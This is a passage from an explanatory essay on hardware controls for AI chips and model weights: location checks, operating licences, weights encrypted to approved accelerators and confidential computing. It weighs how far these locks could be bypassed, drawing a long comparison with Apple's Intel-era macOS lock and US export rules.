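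CSIS thinks some customers would refuse to buy such chips. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of US control through its software. It also sees the H20 affair as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can cause. But if Nvidia was telling the truth, the H20 had no such feature, and China was reacting to talk of one. According to CSIS, the Chinese regulator cited claims from US experts. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it a reason to publicise any doubt about Nvidia's. The affair shows that proposals for off-switches can cause trouble before anyone builds one, but it is weak evidence of how customers in friendlier countries would react.

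Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because it would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else's computers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves open who should decide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as an international "pause button" for halting large AI projects, and accepts that regulation or a treaty would probably have to force manufacturers to include it. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the power among governments, which Ansari considers speculative. If every government had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own chips running whatever the rest decided. A majority rule would avoid both problems, but a country that expected to be outvoted would have good reason to build chips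 without the lock.

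## Tying model weights to approved accelerators

Location checks and operating licences restrict chips, but they would not stop a stolen model from running on chips that lack them. Developers and chip makers are therefore also working on ways to encrypt model weights and release the key only to approved accelerators running approved software.

### A file that runs on any suitable chip

Readable weights depend very little on particular hardware. To run macOS on a PC, volunteers had to replace or imitate Apple's firmware, drivers and sometimes processor instructions. Using weights requires only matrix multiplication and similar arithmetic, which any AI accelerator can do. A thief might have to adapt some code to another company's chips, but that is ordinary programming.

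To run stolen weights, a thief mainly needs enough memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Holding them in memory would take 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 13 if the thief rounded every weight to one byte. Some large models can run on less than a data centre. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, Delgado (2026) announced that up to eight of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers could together run models such as Muse Spark Open.

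A stolen model doesn't need repairs the way a Hackintosh did whenever Apple overwrote an altered file or dropped a driver. The developer can't send it an update that disables it, and it will work as well in five years as on the day of the theft, though newer models will make it less valuable.

The lock therefore has to keep the first readable copy from getting out. Developers can't prevent this by keeping the weights offline, the way cryptocurrency owners keep the keys to their savings. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that the weights have to be on connected machines to answer users' requests, and on research machines for staff to train new models.

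OpenAI published that call in May 2024 and proposed six security measures. The first was trusted computing for accelerators. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and eventually only GPUs belonging to authorised parties would be able to decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent", noted that the equivalent features of ordinary processors had had flaws, and wrote that success was "far from given".

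### How an accelerator gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a full sequence a year later. The table lists its main steps and the people or components the model's developer has to rely on at each one.

| Step | What happens | Whom or what the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The developer encrypts the weights, puts the key in a key service and lists the hardware and software that may receive it | Its own staff, and anyone else who can change the list |
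| Delivery | The encrypted file goes to the data centre | Nobody, as far as secrecy goes |
| Start-up | The server starts a program in a protected part of the machine, and the program creates a temporary pair of keys | The chip makers and the program's authors |
| Attestation | The hardware signs evidence of its identity and software, together with the temporary public key | The chip makers, whose signing keys must still be secret |
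| Checking | A verifier compares the evidence with the developer's list | The verifier, and whoever supplies the expected values |
| Key release | The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it | The key service and its administrators |
| Use | The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model | The hardware's isolation, and the program, which must not leak the weights |

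The exchange uses temporary keys because the data centre's operator relays all the messages. The operator can copy the key service's reply but can't decrypt it, since only the protected program has the matching private key. As in location checks, a new random challenge each time stops the operator from replaying an old attestation from an uncompromised machine.

It would be safer never to decrypt the weights. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

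A server usually has a main processor as well as accelerators, which complicates the last step. In the simplest arrangement, only the accelerator can get the key, and the main processor passes along data that it can't read. In another, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected area and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so keeping the weights secret depends on the protected areas of both chips. Operators can also connect an accelerator that has no protected area to one on the main processor. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

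Unlike an Intel Mac, the server has no key until the key service approves it, and a developer can use a different key for each model or customer. The service can also refuse later requests, so a customer who breaks the contract can't start the model again. But this doesn't protect weights that somebody has already extracted.

### Who could still leak the weights

The key service is an attractive target, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it. The most convenient is with the cloud company that runs the model, because its key service may already be able to check attestations from its own machines. But then an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can add a line to the access policy and decrypt the weights without using an accelerator. A developer that runs its own key service avoids this risk, but has to build the service securely and protect a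 connection over the internet. The third option is inside the protected hardware, so that the key never leaves it. This is harder to engineer, partly because some protected environments cannot store a key when the power is off.

One proposal for especially dangerous models is to keep the key service disconnected until someone needs to load the weights. This would give an intruder fewer opportunities, and any request at an odd time would stand out.

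The program that decrypts the weights also needs scrutiny, because attestation can show that the approved program is running but not that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the program's source code and then build it independently. If their builds are identical, nobody has secretly added a function that copies out the weights. Without this check, everyone else has to trust whoever built the program.

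The developer can't avoid trusting the chip maker. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a verifier that can forward evidence from Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's own attestation service. In that case Nvidia designs the chip, provides the basis for its signature and decides whether the signature is good. A separate verifier helps somewhat. The AI company Cohere uses one run by Intel for a service that protects customers' data, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. But its servers can use Intel or AMD processors, and on an Intel server Intel is vouching for its own product.

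NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is part of its guide for companies that want to run proprietary models on their own premises. In the design it describes, the data centre's operator never gets the keys or the readable weights but can still switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start the program. The guide warns that the design does not protect against a corrupt administrator of the key service or flaws in the code that runs the model.

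### From proposal to products

Much of what OpenAI asked for in 2024 is now on sale, at least for Nvidia's chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips also need protection, a problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic had left aside. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors and is the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. Speed no longer looks like a serious obstacle. Nvidia measured protected models running at up to 98% of normal speed, although this is the best case from the company's own test.

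Nvidia has a commercial reason to want this. It explains in the same guide's introduction that a company that uses a model over the internet has to send out its data, while one that runs models on its own servers can normally use only those with open weights. Encrypted weights would let a company run a proprietary model on its own servers without sending its data to the developer or seeing the weights. Nvidia could then sell servers to customers who now rent access to models.

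Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that Nvidia introduced an option called Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It lets developers of frontier models use whole servers belonging to cloud companies or other businesses while protecting both the model and the data. This is close to what OpenAI described, but the launch doesn't show how many developers have entrusted their best weights to it.

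Google has gone further than most companies in putting a leading model in customers' data centres. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google's system for running Gemini there used Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and supported confidential computing on both the main processors and the GPUs. Google Cloud aimed the system at organisations whose rules or data volumes prevent them from using a public cloud. At Google's cloud conference in 2026, Nvidia described Gemini on its Blackwell chips as a preview. SiliconANGLE presented the encryption as protection for customers' sensitive data, but Google arguably has as much at stake, because customers physically hold the servers with Gemini on them.

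Apple uses similar technology mainly to protect users. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The service ran only in Apple's own data centres when it was introduced in 2024, but in June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would move to Google Cloud, on Nvidia hardware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, wrote that the new platform meets Apple's security goals, and credited Intel as well as Nvidia. According to Nvidia, nobody can look at users' conversations, "not even the system's builders". A service of this size is good evidence that companies can operate confidential computing on accelerators. It is weaker evidence that they can protect weights this way, because a phone user wants to keep a conversation private and has no access to the server.

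The clearest attempt to protect weights from the customer is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that a developer signs a set of conditions and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said WCM differs from existing products because it "protects the model from the customer."

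Some of the largest deployments also depend heavily on human procedures. OpenAI's later security plan for data centres abroad relies on monitoring, audits and direct approval of access. OpenAI also says that some models may carry risks that rule out certain locations, which suggests that it doesn't expect encryption to make every data centre safe.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from the companies that sell them. OPAQUE says it tested its key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec found that the demonstration OPAQUE offers for public download uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that accompany it check the program's logic and skip the GPU's cryptography. Passing them shows that the software follows the standard, but they don't test whether a particular chip can protect secrets.

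Apple (2026) published an audit by Ernst & Young of its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The audit covers May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. This kind of audit examines whether a company's controls support its claims, which is different from hiring people to try to break in.

The most useful independent study is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Only one component of Nvidia's system was open source, so the researchers had to piece together how the system worked from scattered and incomplete information. They experimented on the parts they could reach, made reasoned guesses about the rest, and reported their security findings to Nvidia. In a 2025 conference talk, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan complained that chip makers and cloud companies were developing these protections with limited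 input from other security experts. Secrecy didn't keep Apple's Intel lock from being broken, and here it also makes it hard for developers to judge what they are buying.

Researchers published physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025. Nvidia's guide states that its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, such as timing or power use, that can reveal what a chip is doing. OPAQUE cites the published research and does not claim to have solved the problem. Pogorelec explains that a valid signature can't show whether it came from an authorised chip or from someone who extracted the key from one.

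How much this weakness matters depends on where the chip is. A developer can make up for it in its own data centre with guards, cameras and a rule that nobody works alone, which OpenAI also proposed in 2024. When the chip is in a customer's building, the customer hires the guards, so physical protection is weakest in the arrangement that Nvidia and OPAQUE are promoting, where the customer is one of the people the developer wants to keep out.

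### RAND's levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand, which helps in judging how much protection is enough. The first level covers amateurs, the second professionals looking for easy targets, and the third criminal groups and insiders. The top two, SL4 and SL5, cover attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states.

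Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report's measures for SL4 and SL5, the levels it recommends for models whose theft would be dangerous. The report strongly recommends confidential computing where available, with three conditions. The hardware must include protection against physical attacks. The key to the weights must originate in the protected environment and stay there, which in effect requires the third arrangement for the key service. Auditors must have approved the code that handles the weights.

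By Nvidia's own account, its current design fails the first condition unless the data centre supplies the missing physical protection, so a developer couldn't claim SL4 just by buying the right servers. The design should still stop an intruder who has broken into the data centre's software, or a dishonest administrator with remote access, who are much more common than people who can attack a chip.

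There is little public evidence about which security level the laboratories have reached, and outsiders have no good way to check their defences. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post from late 2025 that gives one writer's view, presented private clouds as a step for laboratories still trying to reach SL5. It gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

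A laboratory may also be at different levels in different places, and a thief, who needs only one copy, can choose where to take it from. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that laboratories run the same models on several clouds and several kinds of chip, and that the least secure of them determines how secure the weights are. As of October 2025, some important accelerators, including Google's TPUs, lacked confidential computing of their own.

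### The weights before encryption

Encryption on the accelerator protects a model only while the model is answering requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat the whole system. A developer normally trains and adjusts a model before encrypting it for customers, so the developer's own machines hold readable weights. A thief might find these easier to reach than the weights on a protected GPU.

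They describe two remedies for the most dangerous models. The developer could train the model on heavily guarded machines and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has an encrypted copy. Or it could train the model inside protected hardware, so that readable weights never exist anywhere else and even its own staff can't copy them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between accelerators could help protect weights during training.

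Either remedy would be awkward for a laboratory. Researchers examine weights to understand what a model has learned, and they alter them to make the next version. If the laboratory destroys the readable weights, it can't easily recover them. If it keeps them inside protected hardware, it has to approve every program its researchers want to run on them, and each new program adds another way for the weights to leak.

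### Building the key into the network

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves depend on particular chips. They train or alter a network so that it gives accurate answers only when combined with a secret stored in those chips. The developer can then publish the weights openly, because the model barely works without one.

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. Suppose a secret in the chip determines which units' totals have their signs reversed. If one of those units has inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 4 and −1, its total is 5, which an approved chip turns into −5. Many networks replace negative totals with zero, so the approved chip passes on 0 while an ordinary chip passes on 5. If the developer trains the network with the reversals in place, its weights will work with them. If the secret is random, about half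 the units will have the wrong sign on an ordinary chip, and the errors build up from one layer to the next.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) tested a scheme of this kind in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. They trained image-recognition networks to depend on a secret key, which approved devices would store on the chip. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points, depending on the network and the set of images. The networks also resisted attempts to restore their accuracy with further training.

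That is a large drop, but the networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and an attack by further training gets easier with more data and computing power. A state that stole a leading model would have plenty of both, and repairing the model would take much less of them than training one from scratch.

The scheme has one advantage over encryption. An attacker who copies the protected memory of a chip running an encrypted model gets the whole model, whereas copying a keyed network yields weights that still need the secret. But the network depends on the secret and hardly at all on the chip, because once the secret leaks, ordinary software can reverse the signs just as well. If every approved chip holds the same secret, as every Intel Mac did, one leak unlocks every copy. A developer could prepare a separate version of the network for each group of chips so that a leaked secret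 unlocks only one version, but that version would still be a complete model.

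## Where the comparison with macOS holds and where it fails

The macOS record supports a simple argument against hardware locks. The manufacturer has to anticipate every attack before the machine leaves the factory, and the owner then has years to attack its checks in private, as often as they like. Apple controlled both the hardware and the software, yet hobbyists without a laboratory got past its first lock in about two months and its second in about one. Microsoft did far better with the Xbox One, but someone eventually broke that too. Once one person has found a bypass, others can often copy it. If unpaid volunteers could break Apple's locks, a government should be able to break Nvidia's, and it would have no reason to announce it.

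Most of this is true, at least for popular consumer products, although "eventually" has meant anything from three weeks to twelve years. The assumption that a bypass always gives attackers what they want is weaker. Hackintosh users wanted macOS without a Mac, and the bypass gave them that on as many PCs as they liked. Someone who unlocks a smuggled H100 can use only that chip, and still has to smuggle the next one.

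### Testing the argument on chips and weights

Location checks are the least like Apple's lock, because the chip's location is measured by a server that its owner doesn't control, while Apple's check ran on the customer's own computer. The closest parallel on the Mac is iPhone Mirroring, which needs a signature that only a genuine T2 chip can produce. The main weakness of location checks, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is that a smuggler could extract a chip's private key. If each chip has its own key, though, the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for nearly every chip.

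The history of macOS on non-Apple computers therefore gives little reason to expect one bypass to defeat location checks everywhere, but it does suggest that many smugglers won't bother with a bypass. Hackintosh owners did without iPhone Mirroring, and a data centre in China can similarly ignore a location challenge from a server in Singapore.

Operating licences are more vulnerable because the check runs inside a device that the owner holds and would benefit from unlocking. If the check is in firmware, one flaw could let a program unlock every chip of that model, as happened with most of the cards under Nvidia's mining limit. Building thousands of checks into the chip's circuits would make this harder. An attacker can sometimes get past a check by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply, but Petrie notes that this is usually unreliable even against a single mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues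 suggest making some chips differently from others, so that an attack on one design would work on only a fraction of them. Manufacturers may resist this because identical products are simpler to make and support, which is also why Apple put one key in every Mac.

The argument from macOS is strongest for encrypted weights. The bypass doesn't need to spread, because the thief can copy the readable weights instead. The first theft should be harder, though. Apple's key was in every Intel Mac, whereas a thief with encrypted weights has to get the key from a guarded service or from an approved chip running the model.

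| | macOS on Intel Macs | Locating chips | Licensing chips | Encrypting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a bypass yields | macOS on any number of PCs | A chip whose true location is hidden | A chip that works without permission | A model that runs on any suitable chips |
| Successes needed | One, by anybody | One for nearly every chip in a shipment | Enough for a useful cluster | One |
| Can one bypass serve everyone? | Yes | Only if a flaw affects a whole model of chip | Yes for a firmware flaw, probably not for circuits | The copied weights can |
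| What the other side can do afterwards | Change the next version | Investigate and stop further sales | Repair the firmware, if the owner has to install updates | Protect the next model |

### What carries over from Apple's lock

Apple's most damaging decision was to put the same key in every Mac, and designers of AI chips have mostly avoided repeating it. Petrie's licences need no secret on the chip, and for designs that do, Petrie recommends using different secrets on each chip.

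Shared secrets still exist outside the chips, in the keys that sign licences and firmware. A thief who copied one of these keys could do at least as much damage as the person who first extracted the key from an Intel Mac. They are much better guarded than a customer's laptop, but guards and administrators can take bribes. Members of the Walker family sold the US Navy's cipher keys to the Soviet Union for well over a decade, which let the Soviets read Navy messages without breaking the ciphers.

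Bellemare (2024) explores ways to trust a protected chip without trusting its manufacturer or the cloud company that runs it. The proposal combines open designs, imaging to check the finished chip against its design, and identities based on tiny physical differences between chips. It would help against a dishonest manufacturer, but not against the theft of a licensing authority's key.

Like a PC, an AI server is a fairly open machine. The owner chooses the operating system and controls the network, so a check in either is likely to fail as Apple's did. A check inside the accelerator is more likely to work, if the owner can't replace the code that enforces it. But existing security features may not be good enough even there. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), the fullest early case for such controls, concedes that companies don't usually design these features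 to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip.

Apple's updates also gave it lasting influence over Hackintosh owners, who wanted new versions of macOS even though these might break their machines. A chip maker's updates give it less influence over someone who has smuggled its chips, because a data centre can keep training models with the software it already has. CNAS proposes a security module that would force owners to install fixes by stopping the chip from running unless its firmware is current.

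### Why AI chips can be easier to protect

After Apple ended Intel support, volunteers got macOS running again by imitating a Mac in software. Hackintosh users could tolerate a slow copy of macOS, but imitation is almost useless for accelerators, which people buy for their speed. A PC could imitate an H100 perfectly and get the right answers, but only at the speed of a PC.

AI developers also need many unlocked accelerators to train a leading model, whereas a Hackintosh owner needed only one working computer. The number of chips needed at any one site may be falling, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those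 models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it was unclear whether models trained this way could keep up.

Large clusters are also easier to inspect than home computers. They need buildings, electricity and cooling, and inspectors can count their chips. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about international agreements partly because physical access can often replace technical controls that aren't ready. US inspectors can't go to China to check smuggled chips, so the United States has only technical controls for those.

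A control on AI chips may be worth having even if it lasts only a few years. The Xbox One's lock outlasted the period when Microsoft most needed it, and accelerators also lose value as newer ones appear. But CNAS notes in a later primer (2024) that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to build a model with a particular dangerous capability. A lock that held for four years could delay that capability, but by the end a much smaller smuggled cluster might produce it. The delay is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to prepare defences.

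### An illustration of what a bypass is worth

The following figures are invented. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 locked chips, each worth $30,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A software bypass with no cost per chip would be worth up to $300 million. If the bypass instead required $5,000 of laboratory work on each chip and ruined a fifth of them, the buyer would spend $50 million and have 8,000 working chips, worth $240 million. The bypass would then be worth $190 million.

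The extra work and the ruined chips take away a little over a third of the value, and this proportion would be the same for a buyer with 100 chips. But the buyer also needs a laboratory. If it costs $20 million to set up, the large buyer still gains $170 million. The small buyer would gain only $1.9 million from unlocking the chips, so it would lose about $18 million overall. A buyer would need about 1,050 chips to break even.

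If a bypass requires work on each chip, it deters small smugglers much more than states, because every group needs its own laboratory or has to send its contraband chips to somebody else's. A software bypass doesn't have this effect, because one person can pay to develop it and everyone else can copy it. The Hackintosh scene consisted almost entirely of small actors, and it depended on bypasses that anyone could copy for free.

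The work alone, excluding the laboratory, would have to cost more than $24,000 per chip to make the attack unprofitable for the large buyer. A state that can't buy the chips legally may value them above the market price. If it would pay $60,000 for a working chip, the work would have to cost more than $48,000. Unlocking all 10,000 chips would also take 40 technicians about a year at one working day per chip, and the chips would be ageing during that time.

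Ansari thinks attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a highly capable state. With these figures, that would be true if attacking each chip cost $50,000, but not if it cost $5,000. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this cost for any of the proposed designs.

The calculation suits operating licences best. A bypass is worth less against location checks, because a chip that fails one still works. For weights, the number of chips hardly matters, since a thief needs to succeed on only one. If nine attempts in ten ruined the chip, the thief would use up ten chips on average and spend about $350,000 at the same prices. That is very little for a copy of a leading model, so protection that is adequate for a warehouse of accelerators might not be adequate for the weights on them.

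### What states have that hobbyists lacked

The hobbyists who ran macOS on non-Apple computers had free time and ordinary PCs. According to Petrie, a state may have people who already work in chip design and manufacturing, equipment for physical attacks, and secret knowledge of weaknesses in cryptography. It can also keep trying after failures that would bankrupt a smuggler.

Such a state might not need to attack chips one at a time. Ansari considers tampering during design, manufacture or packaging the more serious threat, because a flaw hidden then would be in every chip of a production run. In the illustration, this would bring the cost per chip back to zero, and sealing the finished chips would not help. Such tampering would be difficult, since a spy would have to change a design that many engineers check, but the reward would be large.

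Legal threats are also less useful, since a Chinese ministry or a laboratory it protects can ignore the kind of US court order that stopped Psystar.

Apple had little reason to pursue hobbyists and kept the same broken lock for years, so the macOS record doesn't show what happens when both sides try hard. The US government has stronger motives than Apple had, but it would rely on chip makers to do the engineering, and they may lose sales if customers dislike the result. Microsoft didn't have this conflict with the Xbox One, because it designed the console's lock to protect its own revenue.

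### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Nobody had to break the cipher that protected macOS, because the key was available. Location checks, licences and encrypted weights also rely on cryptography, and a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, published on 5 December 2026, makes it harder to assume that all of this cryptography is secure (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, researchers at each company independently found flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on, in tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing one faulty program would not remove them.

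The statement names no algorithm and describes the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. Even so, the companies moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

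The statement doesn't show whether any proposed chip lock is affected. Petrie's off-switch design uses ECDSA, a common signature method that is not one of the post-quantum standards. That is a reason to update the design, but it doesn't mean the companies found a weakness in ECDSA.

A broken algorithm would affect each control differently. If an attacker could forge a licensing authority's signatures, they could write valid licences for every chip that accepted them, without opening any of the chips. If they could work out a chip's private key from its public key, they could have another machine answer location challenges in its place. Either attack would bypass the control at almost no cost per chip, even if the hardware was well protected.

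A future break in the encryption could also expose weights that are safe today. The data centre's operator can keep copies of the encrypted weights and the key service's encrypted reply. If someone in 2030 broke the method that protects the reply, the operator could open a copy saved in 2026 and decrypt the model. The model might be out of date by then, but a developer that sends valuable weights to other companies' data centres has good reason to use the new standards now.

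Some locks would be hard to repair. Ansari points out that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. A regulator could perhaps update a licence check in firmware, but not one built into circuits. Designers could use a post-quantum method from the start, but that would probably need more space, and Ansari already thinks Petrie's small security circuits leave too little room for protection.

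AI can also speed up the search for ordinary software flaws. A shortage of skilled volunteers held back the Hackintosh scene, and AI coding tools probably helped the developer of Stela make up for it. In the illustration, AI would reduce the cost of finding a bypass more than the cost of opening 10,000 chips by hand. AI is therefore a greater threat to a firmware lock than to a good physical enclosure.

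Defenders can use the same tools, and the companies with the strongest models can use them first. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to give defenders time to act. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems write software that verifies how chips are used, and spending at least as much computing power on other AI systems that look for faults in it. But a chip sold in 2027 may have to withstand the AI tools of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so others may find the same weaknesses.

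### Renting chips

An organisation that can't buy AI chips may not need to defeat their locks, because it can rent computing power over the internet. A rented chip can be in its declared building, with a valid licence, while a customer in China trains a model on it.

The United States addressed this with an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Officials will review each licence application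 individually, so the rule is milder than McGuire's description of it as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of restricted chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

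A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies. Ansari describes a similar problem with other computing thresholds and compares it to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, but the customer would look ordinary to each company.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show people. The same chips can train other models, so someone has to check what the customer is running. Confidential computing could make this harder by hiding the customer's program from the data centre's operator. The operator could demand an attestation that the program is approved, but would then need to know what the approved program does.

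For these controls to work, chip exporters and data centres have to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The paperwork failed on this point in Megaspeed's case. McGuire also points out that US rules don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist.

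### Chips without the lock

Only Apple makes macOS, so people who wanted it had to buy a Mac or get past Apple's lock. But a government that wants computing power can use anyone's chips, so if China makes enough good accelerators of its own, it won't need to unlock Nvidia's.

Estimates of how close China is vary widely. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chip manufacturing is generations behind in key areas, and another that some Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a country can design a good chip without being able to make it cheaply in large numbers. The MATCH Act, one of the export-control bills before Congress, is meant to slow Chinese production. According to McGuire, it would ban sales to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These are the most advanced chipmaking tools China can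 still buy.

Strict controls may also encourage the production they are meant to hold back. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. An unpopular lock could have a similar effect if it persuades foreign customers to buy from someone else. CSIS warns that if the government doesn't design policies like the Chip Security Act carefully, they could weaken trust in US chips.

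Older chips are another alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that existing chips, which have few or no hardware guarantees, would keep running for years after new ones had them. Petrie and colleagues also think some groups might stockpile older accelerators or consumer graphics cards, but that intelligence agencies could find them. Even an international agreement couldn't permanently bind a chip-producing country, because the country could start making unlocked chips again.

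Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes more broadly from substitutes like these that people will get round "any single point of control". Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its US competitors, partly by using memory more efficiently. But more efficient methods also help companies that have more chips, and Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. DeepSeek therefore shows that the controls can't stop Chinese AI, but they may still slow it.

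Chatham House would keep the controls and suggests adding limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on how people use models, and checks on who can reach them through the cloud. Getting round all of these would be harder than getting round one. Hackintosh owners who had got past Apple's lock faced a second layer of this kind in its online services.

### Whether to build the controls anyway

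The best argument for building controls into chips is that restricting exports to whole countries is worse. US officials do this because they can't reliably tell who has a chip once a company has exported it, as CNAS explains in its 2024 primer. These restrictions harm honest customers and American companies, and smuggling continues anyway. If officials could check and limit individual chips, they could restrict particular buyers and uses instead.

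The controls could also be ready before anyone needs them. *Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to harden the necessary hardware, so a country that starts only after discovering a danger could go years without the controls. If they were already in the chips, a government could leave them unused until a danger appeared. Petrie and colleagues expect much of the work to help protect model weights, so it would be useful even if the controls were never needed.

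These controls could support an international agreement even if they can be broken. Petrie and colleagues made a simple game-theoretic model of such an agreement and found that it would be stable if detection is quick enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, governments see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if they develop AI without coordination, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good for them as keeping the existing balance of power. As a rough calculation, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero and keeping the agreement counts as 1, cheating is worth at most 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a government would gain almost nothing by it. The result depends on governments judging the dangers this way, and it may not hold for a government that expects to win easily or thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny.

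One argument against the controls is that they would burden lawful owners with licences, updates and the risk of a mistaken shutdown, while the most capable opponents might defeat them, rent chips elsewhere or make their own. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse, which they hope to reduce by sharing control among governments.

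The controls may also arrive too late. Ansari argues that they depend on a few countries making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may no longer be true by the time the controls are developed. CNAS made its estimate in January 2024, and more than two years later Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licences as needing research.

A failed lock could also leave the United States worse off than if it had never relied on one. CNAS suggests rewarding chip makers for adding security features by promising them access to export markets, including relaxed restrictions on lower-risk customers in China. Existing controls would survive a bypass if the government had only added the lock to them, but if it had allowed the sale of 100,000 chips because they were locked, the buyer would then have 100,000 unrestricted chips. A developer takes the same risk when it puts encrypted weights in a data centre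 that it would not trust with a readable copy.

To limit this risk, CNAS suggests that the government export chips to riskier places only as the chips' security features hold up in safer ones, while official programmes pay outsiders to find flaws. CNAS proposes starting with a public prize for finding flaws in AI chips already on sale. The prize would also attract some people who might otherwise break a lock for fun, though a government that found a flaw could still keep it secret. These tests would provide the figure missing from the illustration, the cost of defeating the lock on each chip, before officials approved exports that depend on the lock.
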